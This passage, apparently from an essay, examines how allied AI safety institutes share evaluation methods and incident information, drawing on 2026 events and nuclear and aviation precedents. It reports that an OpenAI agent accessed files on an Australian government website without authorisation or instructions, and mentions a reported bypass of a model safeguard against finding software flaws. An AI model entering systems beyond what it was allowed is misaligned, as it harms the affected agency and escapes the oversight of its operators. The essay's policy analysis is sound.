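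The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and bring out a model's full ability, and what records to keep. NAAIMES (2026) wrote it for outside evaluators, whom businesses and governments will need when they decide how to adopt AI. The guide does not set a level of risk above which a developer must stop, and no government is known to have made it compulsory. The members plan more guidance, particularly on agents.

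The network mostly exchanges methods. Early results from unreleased models and reports of accidents would matter more for safety, but they are harder to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) places several kinds of information in a "gray area", including unfinished research, forecasts of AI capabilities, and detailed test methods. Sharing them would build trust and help smaller institutes learn, but it could also leak research that makes models more capable. Developers might also become less cooperative if an institute passed on their results without asking, which is a serious risk because most pre-release testing depends on companies volunteering their models.

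Members do not agree on how open to be, either. Canada's institute has argued for as much transparency as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or techniques for bypassing safeguards. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for high-quality measurement (CAISI, 2026).

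### When Washington shut its allies out

Britain's institute was one of several bodies that tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version for approved users. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

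*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people was disproportionate (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

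The brief suspension was reportedly due to a weak safeguard. Allied institutes could examine that sort of problem together, and British testers had just spent weeks on this model. The US government instead treated all foreigners as a risk, including those from allied countries.

Access became harder to get in September. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test, and told it that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

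This order of events has some safety advantages. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous until somebody fixes them, and each additional government with access is another that spies could steal from. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so the delay protects the United States but leaves Britain exposed for longer. It also means only one government checks the model at first, and the o1 tests showed how much two testers' results can differ.

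The British institute kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn its request to the companies (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it the next day.

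When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain probably has the best-funded institute of its kind and is one of the United States' closest allies, yet it lost access for some weeks and needed ministers to win it back. Kenya or South Korea would presumably have found it harder to regain access. A developer that expects such interruptions also has less reason to plan its releases around an ally's tests.

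### The Australian portal

In September 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency without instructions. OpenAI knew about the breach weeks before the Australian government did.

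Australia belongs to the testing network and to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand that has shared secrets since the Second World War, so it should have been among the first to hear. But both arrangements are between governments, and in this case a company, OpenAI, held the information. Stronger promises between the American and Australian governments would not have helped unless OpenAI had been required to tell one of them.

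During those weeks, Australian officials could not check what the agent had read or whether it had entered other systems. Other governments lost time too, because a method that works on one government's website may work on another's, and Canberra had no information to share with its allies as an early warning.

In October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If companies comply, the US government will learn of breaches sooner. Allies will benefit only if someone in the government is responsible for passing the reports on, perhaps by a deadline. Otherwise China, which has a new incident line with the US, could hear about accidents involving American agents more reliably than Australia does.

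### Nuclear plants and airliners

Other dangerous industries have been sharing safety information for much longer. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that other plants needed clearer instructions. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

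American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, circulates incident reports and tells chief executives how their plants compare with others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Soviet and Western operators created a similar world association after the Chernobyl disaster, so this kind of sharing does not require an alliance.

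AI companies also have reason to fear a rival's disaster. But most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so one that shut down a plant for repairs did not lose customers to a more careless one. They could therefore be frank about problems at much less risk to their business than OpenAI or Anthropic can. Their example shows that sharing information can improve safety, but it gives little evidence about whether companies would keep sharing in a race.

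In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn pilots at competing airlines. In 1976 the US government opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to report mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots who report promptly also get some protection from penalties.

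Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined the safety records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses that had obviously been dangerous. They did not improve after near misses where the danger was less obvious. Commercial competitors can therefore learn from one another. But an AI agent that wanders into a government website without doing visible damage resembles the less obvious near misses, and other developers may read a report of such an incident without changing anything.

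The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on an ally's safety approval. Boeing developed the plane under pressure to compete with the A320neo, a new model from Europe's Airbus. European and Canadian regulators relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the MAX. After the first crash in October 2018, the American regulator issued an emergency warning that reached airlines and regulators worldwide, but the planes kept flying. A second crash in March 2019 brought the total deaths to 346. China grounded the plane first, Europe a day later, and the United States last.

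Close cooperation on safety between the United States and Europe did not prevent a damaging race between their two manufacturers. It may have made things worse, because each regulator had less reason to check the other's work. The AI institutes could make the same mistake if they divide up tests to save money and then accept each other's results without repeating some of them.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares American efforts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding argues that simple devices, such as the early locks on nuclear weapons, are easy to share because a description is enough. More complex technology also requires know-how that engineers pass on by working closely together, which rivals seldom trust each other enough to do. Allies should find this easier. For example, a written description of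 a test for whether an AI model hides its abilities may be of little use to foreign colleagues unless the person who developed the test can run it on the model with them in person.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often want to disclose evidence of other countries' violations but fear exposing how they obtained it. Using data on intelligence that states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency, they find that states shared more once the agency could better protect secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The change came around the end of the Cold War, when much else was changing, so some of the fall may have other causes.

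If Carnegie and Carson's explanation is right, a secure office for handling incident reports might do more for the AI network than another declaration about openness. An ally could then report that an AI agent had entered its power grid, and the method could stay secret. Carnegie and Carson also note a drawback: states with the most intelligence gain influence by choosing what to reveal. In AI, that state would usually be the United States.

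### The rival outside the alliance

Even perfect information sharing among allies would leave out China, and a British test report would not make American officials less afraid of falling behind it. Rendall and colleagues treat the United States and China as the countries in the race. They argue that regulation can stop a race to the bottom inside one country but is much harder to apply beyond its borders. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

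Sharing could also make the race worse. If allies pool their knowledge and pull ahead, China may decide to hurry. Some race models support this worry. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the players who fell behind were more tempted to be unsafe. In quite a few of the "Intelligence Rising" games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

How far this objection applies depends on what the allies share. The testing network has published much of its work, including its guide, so Chinese evaluators can use it too. Advice on keeping test records does not give anyone a lead, and neither does a warning that an agent has broken into a website, provided the warning leaves out the method. The objection applies more to pooling chips, unreleased models or tools for finding software flaws, which would make the alliance stronger as well as safer. Beijing cannot easily tell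 which kind of sharing is taking place, so publishing the harmless part may also reassure it.

There is no good evidence that allied cooperation on testing has made Chinese developers less careful. China has complained mostly about chip controls, which affect its companies far more. A stronger objection is that sharing among allies will do too little, because it excludes the Chinese developers whose competition American politicians cite as a reason to avoid regulation.

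### Rules for a common market

Allies could use access to their markets to influence that competitor. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU set common safety requirements. To sell in any of these countries, developers would have to pass tests before release and accept independent audits. The governments could also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

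Such a rule would apply to every company. Suppose a safety test takes two months. At present, a developer that skips it reaches all its customers two months sooner than a careful rival. If countries that provide 40% of its revenue refuse untested models, the developer keeps that head start elsewhere but cannot sell the model in those countries until it runs the test. Chinese and American developers would face the same choice, and neither would have to trust the other. Shared test methods would be essential, because a company will not run a different two-month test for each country.

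*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so public demand for common rules was weakest in the two countries with the most powerful developers.

Like any rule on products, the plan would not reach models that are never sold, and it would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download. Companies can also withhold their models, as Meta did with some of its models in Europe in 2024 because of uncertainty about the rules. A country that insists on tests must be prepared to do without the newest AI for a time, and its neighbours may be unwilling to do the same.

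Washington could also interfere. It has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules it dislikes, and Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". The June suspension showed that the US government can cut foreigners off from an American model within hours. This weakens the bargaining position of governments that want to set conditions on access to their markets. But American developers need revenue from foreign customers to pay for their data centres, so a long suspension would hurt them too.

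Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would go further than a market rule. A network of safety institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and could halt its development if the risk was unacceptable. The existing network has no such authority. Governments would first have to agree on the amount, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review differ by a factor of ten thousand. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors overrule their own companies, which the present US government has ruled out.

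On 9 November 2026, France announced a smaller step, a call for independent tests and better incident reporting. It was supported by a group of governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways of shutting their models down, and a public directory would list non-sensitive test results. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. A company that has not signed could still undercut those that have, unless the governments refuse to buy from it.
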